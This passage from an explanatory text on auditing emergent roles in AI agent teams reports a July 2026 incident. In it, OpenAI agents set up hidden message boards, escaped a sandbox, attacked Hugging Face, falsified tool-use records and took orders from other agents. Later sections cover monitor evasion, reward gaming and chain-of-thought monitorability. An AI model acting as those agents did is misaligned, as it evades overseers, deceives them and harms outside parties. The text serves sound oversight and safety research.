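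It also helps to take the replacement vector from a robot in nearly the same situation, and to move from the original vector to the replacement in small steps. If the robot switches roles partway through and drives sensibly throughout, that is better evidence that the vector encodes its role than if it fails abruptly at the end.

Grupen tested whether unfamiliar values explained why performance fell when he replaced an agent's estimate of the direction its teammate faced. He found the direction each agent faced most often and averaged the estimates that its teammate's network produced for that direction. He used this familiar estimate as the replacement value, then rearranged its numbers to represent the other three directions. Performance fell whichever direction he used. The drop was therefore probably not caused by an unfamiliar value, although its combination with the agent's other concepts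 may still have been unusual.

### Roles stored in several places

A swap can also fail because the network stores the role more than once. The full MARC system gives each agent one vector for its own role and another for its teammates' roles. Kolawole and colleagues swapped each kind separately in the Switch Riddle:

| Agents in the team | Drop after swapping own-role vectors | Drop after swapping teammate vectors |
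|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 1.10 |
| 7 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

An auditor who tested only the own-role vectors in a team of three would have concluded that roles had almost no effect. In the version without teammate vectors, a team of three lost 1.95 points after the same swap.

An agent's role may be stored in more than one place, so researchers can swap the possible stores between agents one at a time and then together. Suppose warehouse robots take on another robot's job in 12 of 100 cases when given its role vector, in 15 when given its memory, and in 85 when given both. This would suggest that either store can keep a robot in its job when the other changes. The low rate for the role vector alone would then not mean that the observation controls the job.

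However, each component added to the swap makes the conclusion less specific. If the auditor moves everything from C's network into A's, the test in effect puts C in A's place. If A then behaves as C usually does, this shows that the job depends on the robot's internal state rather than its surroundings, but not that the role vector plays a special part. The useful finding is the smallest set of components that transfers the behaviour.

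### Uncertain human labels

The human labels are uncertain too. In the warehouse example, they differ from the latent groups for 10 of the hours, and the person labelling could have been wrong about any of these. A robot that pushes a box aside on its way to a shelf is arguably doing both jobs.

A second person should therefore label the same hours without seeing the first set of labels. If the two people agree in only 90 hours out of 100, a latent group that matches each person's labels 90% of the time does as well as another human reader. The auditor can also give the 10 disputed hours to a third person, mixed with undisputed ones so that the disputed hours don't stand out. If the third person's labels match the latent group in most of the disputed hours, the original agreement figure underestimated how well the group matches behaviour.

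A swap test is better done without broad labels. The auditor can write down in advance that a left turn counts as fetching and a right turn as clearing, and count the turns. Such a simple rule rarely works for language-model answers. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues instead scored every answer against the criteria for all six roles, to check that steering raised the score for the intended role rather than for every role. They also had a judge guess the intended role without being told it, and had people check the judge's scores blind.

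Gao and colleagues' objection still applies even if the labels are perfect, because labels describe behaviour, and agents that act alike may do different things for their team. To connect a latent role with a functional one, the auditor has to measure the team's results during the intervention. For D, the auditor would clamp its vector to a typical fetcher's value in the simulator and count deliveries. If D leaves the crossing, and A and B begin to block each other as they did on the day D was off the floor, D's vector helps keep it at the crossing and the team depends on it being there.

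## Reconstructing roles after an incident: OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of language-model agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity test tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone, so the designers had not given any of them a role in a team. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages on a shared board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had received tasks with no solution and were looking for another way to pass.

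OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they could establish in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had messages, action records and written reasoning, so they could look for declared and behavioural roles. They had much less evidence about functional roles and none about latent ones.

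### The records

Wijk and colleagues worked from two sets of records. One was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Reassembled, the entries formed more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes for itself before it acts. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long.

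The first set of about 285 transcripts was skewed because OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues took 15 messages about the attack and found the writers of only three in that set, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found six. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set, from agents that had used the main board during the period. This simpler selection rule suits an audit of roles better because a search for intrusion can miss agents that only asked a question or passed on a file.

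### Tracing messages to agents

To check how complete the final set was, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for their writers. The agent found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases, the likely writer but not the action in six, and no writer in one. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in the set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Some transcripts have gaps, so the records capture a little over 90% of it.

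They also traced messages to readers. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts in sections and listed the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read and acted on. Matching the two lists connected many writers with their readers. Each reading received a score from 1 to 5 for how much it changed what the reader did. This method comes closer to measuring functional roles than counting messages does, since an ignored message adds nothing to its writer's influence. But the score is a model's judgement, and a reader who changed course might have done so without the message.

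The order of events also matters, because it distinguishes an agent that proposes a plan from one that repeats it an hour later. The transcripts did not give a time for each action, so Wijk and colleagues estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but an estimate could be hours off where known times were sparse.

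Names also needed checking, because Wijk and colleagues could not tell at first whether a name on the board always belonged to the same agent. With the fuller set, they could trace almost any message to its writer, and found that names usually stayed with one agent. In one exception, on 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, although at least one reader acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

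### Six roles

Wijk and colleagues describe agents in six roles that matter for an audit:

| Role | What the agent did | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | Posted the first message on the main board | The board's log and the founder's transcript |
| Successor | Took over the founder's notes and projects | Messages and reasoning from both agents |
| Coordinator | Sent assignments to other agents | Counts of messages sorted by an AI model |
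| Workstream owner | Took charge of one project or shared resource | Assignments and other agents' reactions |
| Recruiter | Persuaded agents to run risky experiments | Messages from selected projects |
| Test subject | Ran an experiment that could make its own task fail | Messages, reasoning and sometimes a transcript that ends abruptly |

"Founder" is a behavioural role that the agent seems not to have recognised. It was stuck on its task and posted a request for help, and other agents found the message and copied the method. Its reasoning suggests it believed many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment. It founded only the main board. Other agents had started a less popular one about five hours earlier.

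The successor is the best-supported role of the six. About ten hours after the main board began, a newcomer announced that it had the same task as the founder and a much larger *budget*, the amount of computing an agent may use before its run ends. The founder decided to hand over its research and sent a file of notes. In its reasoning, the newcomer calls the founder its predecessor, so both transcripts and the board support this role. The newcomer then became the coordinator discussed below.

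Budget probably explains much of the division of labour. The founder handed over to an agent that could run longer. The coordinator often chose long-running agents as recruiters, and the recruiters looked for test subjects that had little budget left and so had less to lose. Budget does not explain every role, since other agents persuaded one agent with a very large remaining budget to become a test subject. The agents were mostly copies of one model, but OpenAI had given them different tasks, budgets and starting times. As with the speaking orders and starting dates in earlier studies, an auditor should examine such differences before concluding that the team invented its roles.

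The agent named as a project's owner was not always the one that completed it. In one project, agents tried to predict when their machines would restart. The coordinator made an agent called US58 the owner, and US58 tried many approaches without much progress. Another agent, NEWSIG, later built the monitoring system that worked. A chart of roles based only on the assignments would show US58 in charge and leave out NEWSIG's contribution.

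In another case, one agent had sole responsibility for a shared file when the file disappeared and the agent stopped answering. A teammate hesitated to break the one-writer rule, looked up how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown and, when nobody objected, uploaded a backup. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate. Unlike the absent teammate in El Kandoussi's group chats, which had never done any work, this owner had been doing a job. The takeover shows that the job mattered to the team but that another agent could do it.

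The evidence is stronger for what the test subjects wrote than for what they did. One agent promised to run an experiment, reasoning "We should obey collective", and then tried to put it off for two hours. It appears to have decided to go ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its word, but Wijk and colleagues could not confirm from their notes that it ran the experiment. They also could not determine how the experiment ended for the agent with the very large budget.

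### How much one agent coordinated

The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods, falling from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. The estimates are rough because they compare counts from two ways of deciding what an assignment is.

The agents that received these assignments often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents sampled at random, nine had received work that started with the coordinator. The sample is small, and agents that received an assignment may not have carried it out. Many agents were working on the same projects before the coordinator got involved, so it may have assigned some work that agents would have done anyway.

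This agent was one of several that worked as coordinator, at different times and for different projects. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls it the "new boss" and describes the team as a sprawling hierarchy, but the team seems to have been organised more loosely. Other agents sent about nine in ten assignments, and the coordinator was not a main organiser of the attack on Hugging Face. JAN183411 and LILY were among the agents that organised it, dividing the attack into "lanes" and assigning agents to them. The successor sent some assignments once the attack was under way, then seems to have stopped.

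The agents' stated reasons for joining the attack also suggest that they were loosely organised. An AI model tagged the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and could give an agent more than one tag. Of these agents, 97 cited access to the scoring system or information about it, while only 25 cited a direct assignment or a division of labour and 21 cited helping other agents. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the tags in detail, but a few errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

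The agents could have moved together without anyone directing them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same unreleased research model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had solved. Copies of one model that face the same kind of problem and read the same news might well reach the same decision. A count of who joined therefore cannot show whether anyone directed them. Berg and colleagues' coalition method had the same difficulty with shared inputs.

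Counting types of message has a similar weakness. Wijk and colleagues sorted messages from 7 to 13 July by their opening words and found 3,810 coordination messages, 37,386 that shared information or ideas, and 19,261 questions or requests. The true number of instructions is probably higher than these counts suggest, because the sorting rule counts replies as information and at least one of the coordinator's assignments begins with the marker for a reply. The counts are therefore only weak evidence that agents spent little time organising one another.

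Better evidence of influence comes from agents that changed their plans because of a message. OpenAI quotes the reasoning of agents that decided to wait after JAN183411 asked everyone to hold. Another agent asked the board for permission to email a stranger and dropped the plan after one veto. These conventions did not always work. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, and another complained that a teammate kept ignoring requests to pause. The successful cases show that a hold or a veto could affect an agent's next action, but as selected examples they do not show how often this happened.

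OpenAI reports that its agents began to divide labour without being told to, with some searching for credentials, for example, and others handling communication. It gives examples of this but no counts. An auditor could use the message data to compute a division-of-labour index, treating the workstream of each message as the task. The auditor would need to compute it over short periods, because hundreds of agents switched projects on 11 July. The workstream categories would also need refining, because the AI classifier often confused two of the main ones and Wijk and colleagues had to merge them.

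### An agent mistaken for a phase

The founder had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, and its successor kept "PHASEONE" and changed the ending. Wijk and colleagues kept seeing "PHASEONE" in messages and reasoning, and at first took it for a phase of one of the large projects. They learned on their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually the successor, that was handing out much of the work.

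The mistake was reasonable, because "phase one" is what a project would call its first stage. Wijk said in a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express that the agents' many code words often confused the AI systems helping with the analysis. Cotra said in the same article that the team learned about the agents' complex organisation only on its last day at OpenAI. An auditor who sees a recurring term should therefore check early whether any messages come from a sender with that name. In this case, the check required transcripts from nearly all the writers, which the first two visits did not provide.

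### AI analysts that believed the agents

Because nobody could have read all the transcripts in the time available, Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. This cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied. These analyst agents wrote more than a thousand pages. They made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft figure and reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets.

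They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One analyst described a deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had overstated the problem because the agent had approval from the "board", which was made up of the other agents taking part. In the New York Times article, Wijk called the analysis "very credulous".

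This bias could make the team look better organised than it was, and Wijk and colleagues say their analysts may have exaggerated how coordinated the agents were. The agents wrote about owners, teams, deadlines and vetoes as if everyone followed firm rules. An analyst that accepts this language will report the roles agents declared as the roles they performed. One safeguard is to have the analyst list an agent's actions with names and job titles removed, and only then compare the list with the titles.

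GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have detected a lie. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks this will probably change. Using another developer's model as the analyst would reduce the risk of the analyst favouring copies of itself, but that model might be just as credulous.

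Wijk and colleagues ran separate searches of the transcripts for team structures and large joint projects, but had little time to read and use the results. Their account of roles therefore relies on a few projects they followed closely, and the unread results could contain more roles or counterexamples to the ones they describe. About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified records of tool use. Every case the investigators found was a small test, but they could not rule out others.

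### When the coordinators stopped

The closest thing to a test of the coordinators' functional role happened by accident. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including JAN183411, stopped at once. By early that morning, all eleven agents that GPT-5.6 Sol had classed as the attack's most important coordinators were gone. Activity on the board then fell sharply.

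The drop is not good evidence that the other agents depended on the eleven coordinators. Many agents without a coordinating role stopped at the same time as the coordinators, which would have reduced the number of messages in any case. The attack had also produced little that helped the agents with their tasks, so the remaining ones had less reason to continue. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many runs ended together, but they suspect that an outside process killed them.

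An auditor could learn a little more from the event by measuring how much work each surviving agent did before and after 01:30, and checking whether it fell further in projects that had lost their coordinator. It would also help to know how quickly another agent took over. By 13 July, an agent called CDA23 was coordinating others, so the team, or what remained of it, could fill the position again. Coordination may therefore have mattered even if it didn't depend on any particular agent.

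A controlled test would rerun the team with and without a particular agent, or change one message and see how the agents that read it respond. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because they could not query the research model behind most of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. Nobody could look for latent roles, either by fitting a probe for "coordinator" or by testing whether a direction in the model's hidden states made an agent more likely to hand out work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, which is considerably more access than its staff had here.

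### Trained to collaborate

The roles were emergent, but the agents' readiness to work together probably came from their training. In a fraction of its training and evaluation samples, OpenAI gives models tools to delegate work and communicate with other agents. It believes the unauthorised communication began when models generalised from this training to settings where they were meant to work alone. According to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, the company trained the research model to advance capabilities including persistence and multi-agent collaboration. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has said in interviews summarised by Understanding AI that the company sometimes trains models alongside other agents and encourages them to reach objectives together.

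The agents may also have had practice with message boards. In May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking others for it, and further notes followed. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents running on the research model had trained while such an unintended board existed. Monitoring also showed that severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

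This evidence makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but a rise during training does not isolate the cause, because the model was also changing in other ways, including becoming more likely to probe the limits of its environment. A comparison with a similar model trained without collaboration would provide much stronger evidence. One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that collaboration training could explain why agents accepted assignments from strangers, but this question was outside the scope of their investigation. Even a full answer would explain only why the agents were willing to take on roles, not why one became a recruiter and another a test subject.

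### The dispute over access

OpenAI decided what the investigators could study. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the scope as only 7 to 13 July. The investigators could examine the logs only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty.

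Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, said in the New York Times article that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened and arguably left out the most important part, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, rejected the idea that intellectual property justifies tight limits, since outside experts can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems. OpenAI answered that the collaboration sets an important precedent and that the company will use what it learned to support future investigations.

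Wijk and colleagues were more appreciative. They say that OpenAI was forthcoming, shared additional data when they asked, and redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls during drafting, but they stand by their findings.

After 13 July, another set of agents rediscovered the board and began using the earlier agents' system of signatures. The investigators did not study this second wave because it fell outside the agreed period, so the evidence does not show whether it also produced a successor, recruiters and test subjects. If it did, the roles would look like a regular result of the set-up, but if the agents organised themselves differently, the July pattern might have depended on a few early events.

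Outsiders also cannot repeat the audit, because they cannot redraw the sample of 30 agents or retag the 100 that joined the attack. The report explains its methods, shows many messages and states its uncertainties, but the roles in this case still depend heavily on trust in three investigators and the company that chose their data. This falls short of the standard that an audit should rest on records others can inspect again.

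### A public archive without the reasoning

collusion.wiki is a public collection of about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, most of them written on an old German-language wiki between May and July 2026. The agents were answering timed research questions and used the wiki to share answers and techniques, although they were not supposed to be able to write to the internet. The compilers believe that these agents were a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. They also inferred that the agents were OpenAI's, partly from the agents' names and network addresses.

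Anyone can download the posts, so two auditors could group the same records independently and compare their results. They could count each agent's questions and answers, and how often other agents adopt its techniques. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an apparent "expert" may have only started earlier. Sorting the posts by question and time would help auditors distinguish expertise from an early start.

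The archive contains only the agents' posts, not their private reasoning, so an auditor can see that one agent followed another's suggestion but not whether it did so because of who made it. The more than 3,700 names in the archive are also hard to interpret. Agents built them from features of their tasks and from dates that differed between runs, so the names reflect the assignment more than a role. Wijk and colleagues could check names against transcripts, but an auditor with only the public posts cannot tell whether a name that appears forty times belongs to one agent or several.

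## Overseeing a team whose roles were never specified

Somebody has to answer for a team even if nobody assigned its roles. Suppose the warehouse company adds twelve language-model agents to its office. They order stock, pay suppliers and change the robots' software, and they decide among themselves who does what. The manager responsible for them has no organisation chart to check their work against, so the manager has to draw one up from evidence and keep it current. A workable procedure has six steps:

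1. List the roles that could do serious damage.
2. Record assignments, messages and actions where the agents can't alter them.
3. Measure how the team shares out those roles in a normal period, then watch for changes.
4. Compare at least two readings of each role that don't share a source of error.
5. Decide in advance what a mismatch triggers and who acts on it.
6. Choose which transcripts people will read, so that rare roles have a good chance of turning up.

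### Roles that carry risk

Most differences between agents don't matter for safety. The manager can start with the agents that delegate, approve, hold credentials or check others' work:

| Role | How it can do damage | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Delegator | One bad instruction reaches many agents | Assignments sent, and how many recipients acted on them |
| Approver | Unsafe actions go ahead | Approvals, refusals and the time spent on each |
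| Credential holder | An agent uses the company's authority outside the team | Every use of a password, key or payment account |
| Checker | Errors pass as verified work | The share of deliberately planted errors it catches |

Overseers can identify agents' behavioural roles by counting task assignments, approvals and credential use. Planting errors comes closer to testing whether an agent performs the function its role implies. If an agent marks 200 invoices as checked but misses 18 of the 20 false ones planted among them, the team has an agent in the checker role but little effective checking.

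*Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) argues that groups of language-model agents can serve as a medium for artificial life research. It points out that such agents can take up or drop a role on their own. A list of risky agents therefore goes out of date, so the manager should list risky actions instead. The manager should also look for dangerous combinations of actions, such as one agent both requesting and approving a payment.

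### Records the agents can't alter

The program that carries out the agents' tool calls should write the action log, because a log that agents write themselves shows only what they declare. In the July 2026 incident, some transcripts contained falsified records of tool use.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend write-once storage, which prevents anyone from editing a saved transcript. The guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, but the same precaution suits a team of agents at work. Write-once storage preserves false statements as well as true ones, so the log should keep what an agent wrote separate from what the program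 observed.

For each assignment, the manager needs to know who sent it, who received it and whether the recipient accepted it. Every agent needs a permanent identifier, since it may change its name. The record should also include the agents' memory files. Najarro and colleagues describe *Agents of Chaos*, a study of six agents whose identity, memory and routines were stored in files that the system repeatedly inserted into their prompts. The agents could edit these files as they ran, so an agent's declared role could change without any message to its teammates.

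The manager should also record where each agent's work went. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the September guidelines, adds that developers should be able to find every later use of a misaligned model's output, for example as training data. In the office, these records would let the manager undo orders based on a bad stock forecast.

### Baselines and windows

Suppose the twelve agents make 100 approvals a week, and agent 7 made 10 a week on average during a normal three months. If each approval went to an agent independently, its weekly count would have a standard deviation of

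$$\sqrt{100\times0.1\times0.9}=3.$$

A week with 20 approvals would then be more than three standard deviations above average and worth checking. A much lower threshold would cause too many false alarms, because tracking four measures for twelve agents over 52 weeks means 2,496 comparisons. Even if normal activity crossed the threshold only once in 1,000 comparisons, there would be two or three false alarms a year. Real approvals often arrive in batches, so the manager should base the threshold on how much the baseline weeks varied rather than on the formula.

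Comparing each week only with the one before misses slow changes. If agent 7's share of approvals rises by one percentage point a week, it goes from 10% to 36% in half a year. Comparing each week with the original baseline reveals the change. Long windows can hide fast changes, as they did when the warehouse robots swapped jobs mid-shift, so the manager needs daily, weekly and quarterly figures.

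Some risks appear only in a sequence of actions. Agent 7 might ask for a payment key on Monday, change a supplier's bank details on Tuesday and pay the supplier on Wednesday. These steps could each be routine but together amount to fraud. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole trajectories.

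A baseline describes usual behaviour, which may not be acceptable. If agents 3 and 7 had always approved each other's payments, their behaviour would match the baseline. A person therefore has to review the baseline before anyone uses it, and again after each change of model or prompt.

### Six channels of evidence

Najarro and colleagues list six channels through which an observer can study an agent. They took four from an existing framework for interpreting single models and added the agentic and stigmergic channels. *Stigmergy* is coordination through traces left in a shared environment. They don't sort the channels by kind of role, but the match is fairly direct:

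| Channel | What the observer examines | Most relevant kind of role |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Regular patterns in what the agent does with its inputs | Behavioural |
| Attributional | Which inputs or internal components caused an output | Functional, when the input came from a teammate |
| Concept-based | Features of the hidden states that stand for single concepts | Latent |
| Mechanistic | Internal circuits that carry out a computation | Latent |
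| Agentic | Reasoning text and answers to questions | Declared |
| Stigmergic | Tool calls, shared files and other traces | Behavioural |

None of the six establishes a whole agent's functional role without a further test. Attribution might show that agent 3's message changed agent 7's decision, but agent 7 might have received the same advice elsewhere if agent 3 had been absent. To find out what the team would lose, the manager has to rerun the work without agent 3.

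Najarro and colleagues argue that these groups are unusually easy to interpret for such complex systems, because the agents communicate in natural language. But they caution that agents' written accounts of themselves can be deceptive or incomplete, and recommend combining evidence from several channels.

Combining channels helps only if their errors are independent. Suppose each of two readings misses a dangerous role one time in five. Both miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases if their errors are independent, but can both miss it in 20% if they depend on the same sentence. For example, a probe on the hidden state and a judge reading the message might both rely on the words "I only reviewed the invoice". The bank's payment record is a better second reading because it doesn't depend on those words.

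### Asking the agents

The simplest way to use the agentic channel is to ask an agent what it does. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious approach, *agentic interpretability*, in which a model talks at length with a person, works out what the person knows, and uses this to help the person understand the model.

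Suppose the manager asks agent 7 who decides which invoices to pay. The agent might answer that agent 3 keeps a priority list and, since the manager hasn't seen it, say where it is. The manager can then open the file and check who edits it, so the answer is useful as a lead even before anyone knows whether it is true. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also reports that asking follow-up questions and monitoring the reasoning behind the answers made the models it tested easier to monitor.

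However, an agent may not know its functional role. Robot D cannot know that A and B steer around it, and the founder of the July message board does not seem to have realised it was the founder. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach depends on cooperative models and may miss important behaviour in deceptive ones. They think methods that inspect the network directly may be more suitable for high-stakes safety work.

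Kim and colleagues also suggest combining the two approaches by changing a model's internal components while asking it to explain the effects. A false explanation would then have to fit the results of each change. This could be a demanding test of an agent's account of its role, but they present it as a research direction, not a tested method.

Such an interview is hard to repeat because two managers will ask different questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary report at the end. The manager can then compare each claim in the report with the action log, and so can another auditor.

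A manager's questions can also influence the team. An agent asked "Are you in charge of payments?" might start acting as if it were. It is safer to question a copy of the agent, restored from its saved state and given no access to tools or teammates.

### What a mismatch triggers

The manager should write the responses down before an incident, when there is no deadline to make an innocent explanation attractive. For the office team, they might be:

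| Mismatch | Response |
|---|---|
| An agent describes itself as a researcher but uses a payment key | Suspend the key, then investigate |
| Two agents repeatedly approve each other's payments | Require a person's approval until the review is complete |
| A checker approves nearly everything within seconds | Plant errors the same day |
| An agent changes its title but not its actions | Record the change and carry on |

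OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind for its training runs and evaluations in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under the September guidelines, according to IT之家, the affected run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The guidelines also give several senior managers a veto over each training run and make the managers in charge answer for incidents. A team with emergent roles needs named people like these even more, because none of its agents has formal responsibility.

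Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July incident through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. The agents did not breach Hugging Face's systems until more than 30 hours later. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying this incident, so a different incident would be a harder test.

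OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing it covers, according to Help Net Security. Pausing an agent can also harm the team if others depend on it, as A and B depend on D. The manager should test in a simulator what happens when each important agent stops, and use narrower responses where they are enough. OpenAI also reduced *standing privileges*, the permissions an account holds all the time. In the office, an agent could receive a payment key for one invoice and lose it afterwards, which would limit the damage it could do even before anyone responds.

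### How many transcripts to read

A program can count every agent's actions, but people can read only a small share of the transcripts. Suppose a team has 1,200 agents, about as many as used the message board in July, and an auditor reads 30 transcripts chosen at random. If a single agent coordinates the others, the sample has a 2.5% chance (30/1,200) of including its transcript. To have a 95% chance of including it, the auditor would have to read 1,140 transcripts.

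For a role held by a share *p* of the agents, the chance that *n* random draws all miss it is approximately

$$P(\text{miss})=(1-p)^n.$$

If 1% of agents hold the role, 30 draws miss it with probability $0.99^{30}=0.74$. To bring this down to 5%, the auditor needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}=298.1,$$

which means 299 draws. The formula assumes a very large team. In a team of exactly 1,200, each transcript that the auditor reads leaves fewer to choose from, and 264 are enough.

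Sampling by inferred role can make an auditor much less likely to miss a dangerous role. Suppose message counts identify 40 agents that send many assignments, and these include all 12 agents with the dangerous role. If the auditor reads 15 transcripts from this group and 15 from the other 1,160 agents, the chance of missing the role is less than 0.1%, compared with 74% when all 30 transcripts are chosen at random.

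If the count picks out the wrong agents, this plan works less well than ignoring the inferred roles. The 12 might phrase their assignments as suggestions, which would put them all among the 1,160. Only 15 of the 30 draws could then include them, and the chance of missing them all would rise to 85%. It is therefore worth drawing part of the sample from the whole team and using more than one reading to form the groups.

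The auditor also has to weight the results, because each of the 15 transcripts from the larger group represents about 77 agents, while each from the smaller group represents fewer than three. A single dangerous delegator among the 15 from the larger group could mean there are dozens more.

An auditor can also look for a coordinator by using messages to trace each sampled agent's assignments back to their source. This will probably reveal a coordinator even if the sample doesn't include it. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that started with the July coordinator. If the true share was 30%, only about one in 44,000 random samples of 30 would include no recipients. If it was 10%, 96% of samples would still include at least one. Tracing assignments won't reveal an agent that holds a credential but sends no assignments, so auditors also need a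 complete log of credential use.

### When training rewards a readable role

A manager who finds the team's roles hard to read could train the agents to make them clearer, for example by rewarding them whenever an automated reader can identify each agent's role. But the agents could earn this reward without changing how they work. Suppose an agent loses 0.3 points for the time it spends checking an invoice and gains 0.2 for stating a clear role. An agent that writes "I am the checker" and skips the check gains the 0.2 without losing the 0.3. Unless missed errors reduce its score by more than 0.3 points, training will favour claiming the role without doing the check.

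Penalties can also make a reading less reliable. Suppose agents delegate without permission in 100 episodes and a monitor detects 90 of them. Training then penalises the detected cases, which cuts them from 90 to 9 but leaves the other 10 unchanged. Unauthorised delegation has fallen by 81%, but the monitor now catches only 9 of the 19 remaining cases, or 47%. This can happen without any agent intending to hide, because the penalty applies only to what the monitor detects.

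Developers face the same problem with *monitorability*, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls monitoring reasoning text promising but fragile, and urges developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The Indian Express reports that, under OpenAI's September guidelines, automated graders scoring a model's work in training should not see the model's reasoning.

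OpenAI accidentally let graders score its models' reasoning in some of its training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which found no clear damage to monitorability. A limited amount of this grading may therefore do little harm, although small effects are hard to measure.

Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't guarantee that it stays easy to monitor, because other parts of training matter too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had described its models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. When the reasoning ran to roughly 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5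 Thinking obeyed an instruction to alter it 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning text.

These figures measure what Astra can do when instructed, which may differ from what it does on its own. OpenAI says its evidence of evasion comes largely from such tests, and that it found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. It also reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the model's reasoning.

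The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models can do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over what it writes. In December, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to meet monitorability criteria before their models pass a first capability limit, but left open how to enforce this.

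The office team's manager should test the role reader again whenever the model changes. One test is to tell a copy of an agent to do one job while writing as if it were doing another, then count how often the role reader detects the mismatch.

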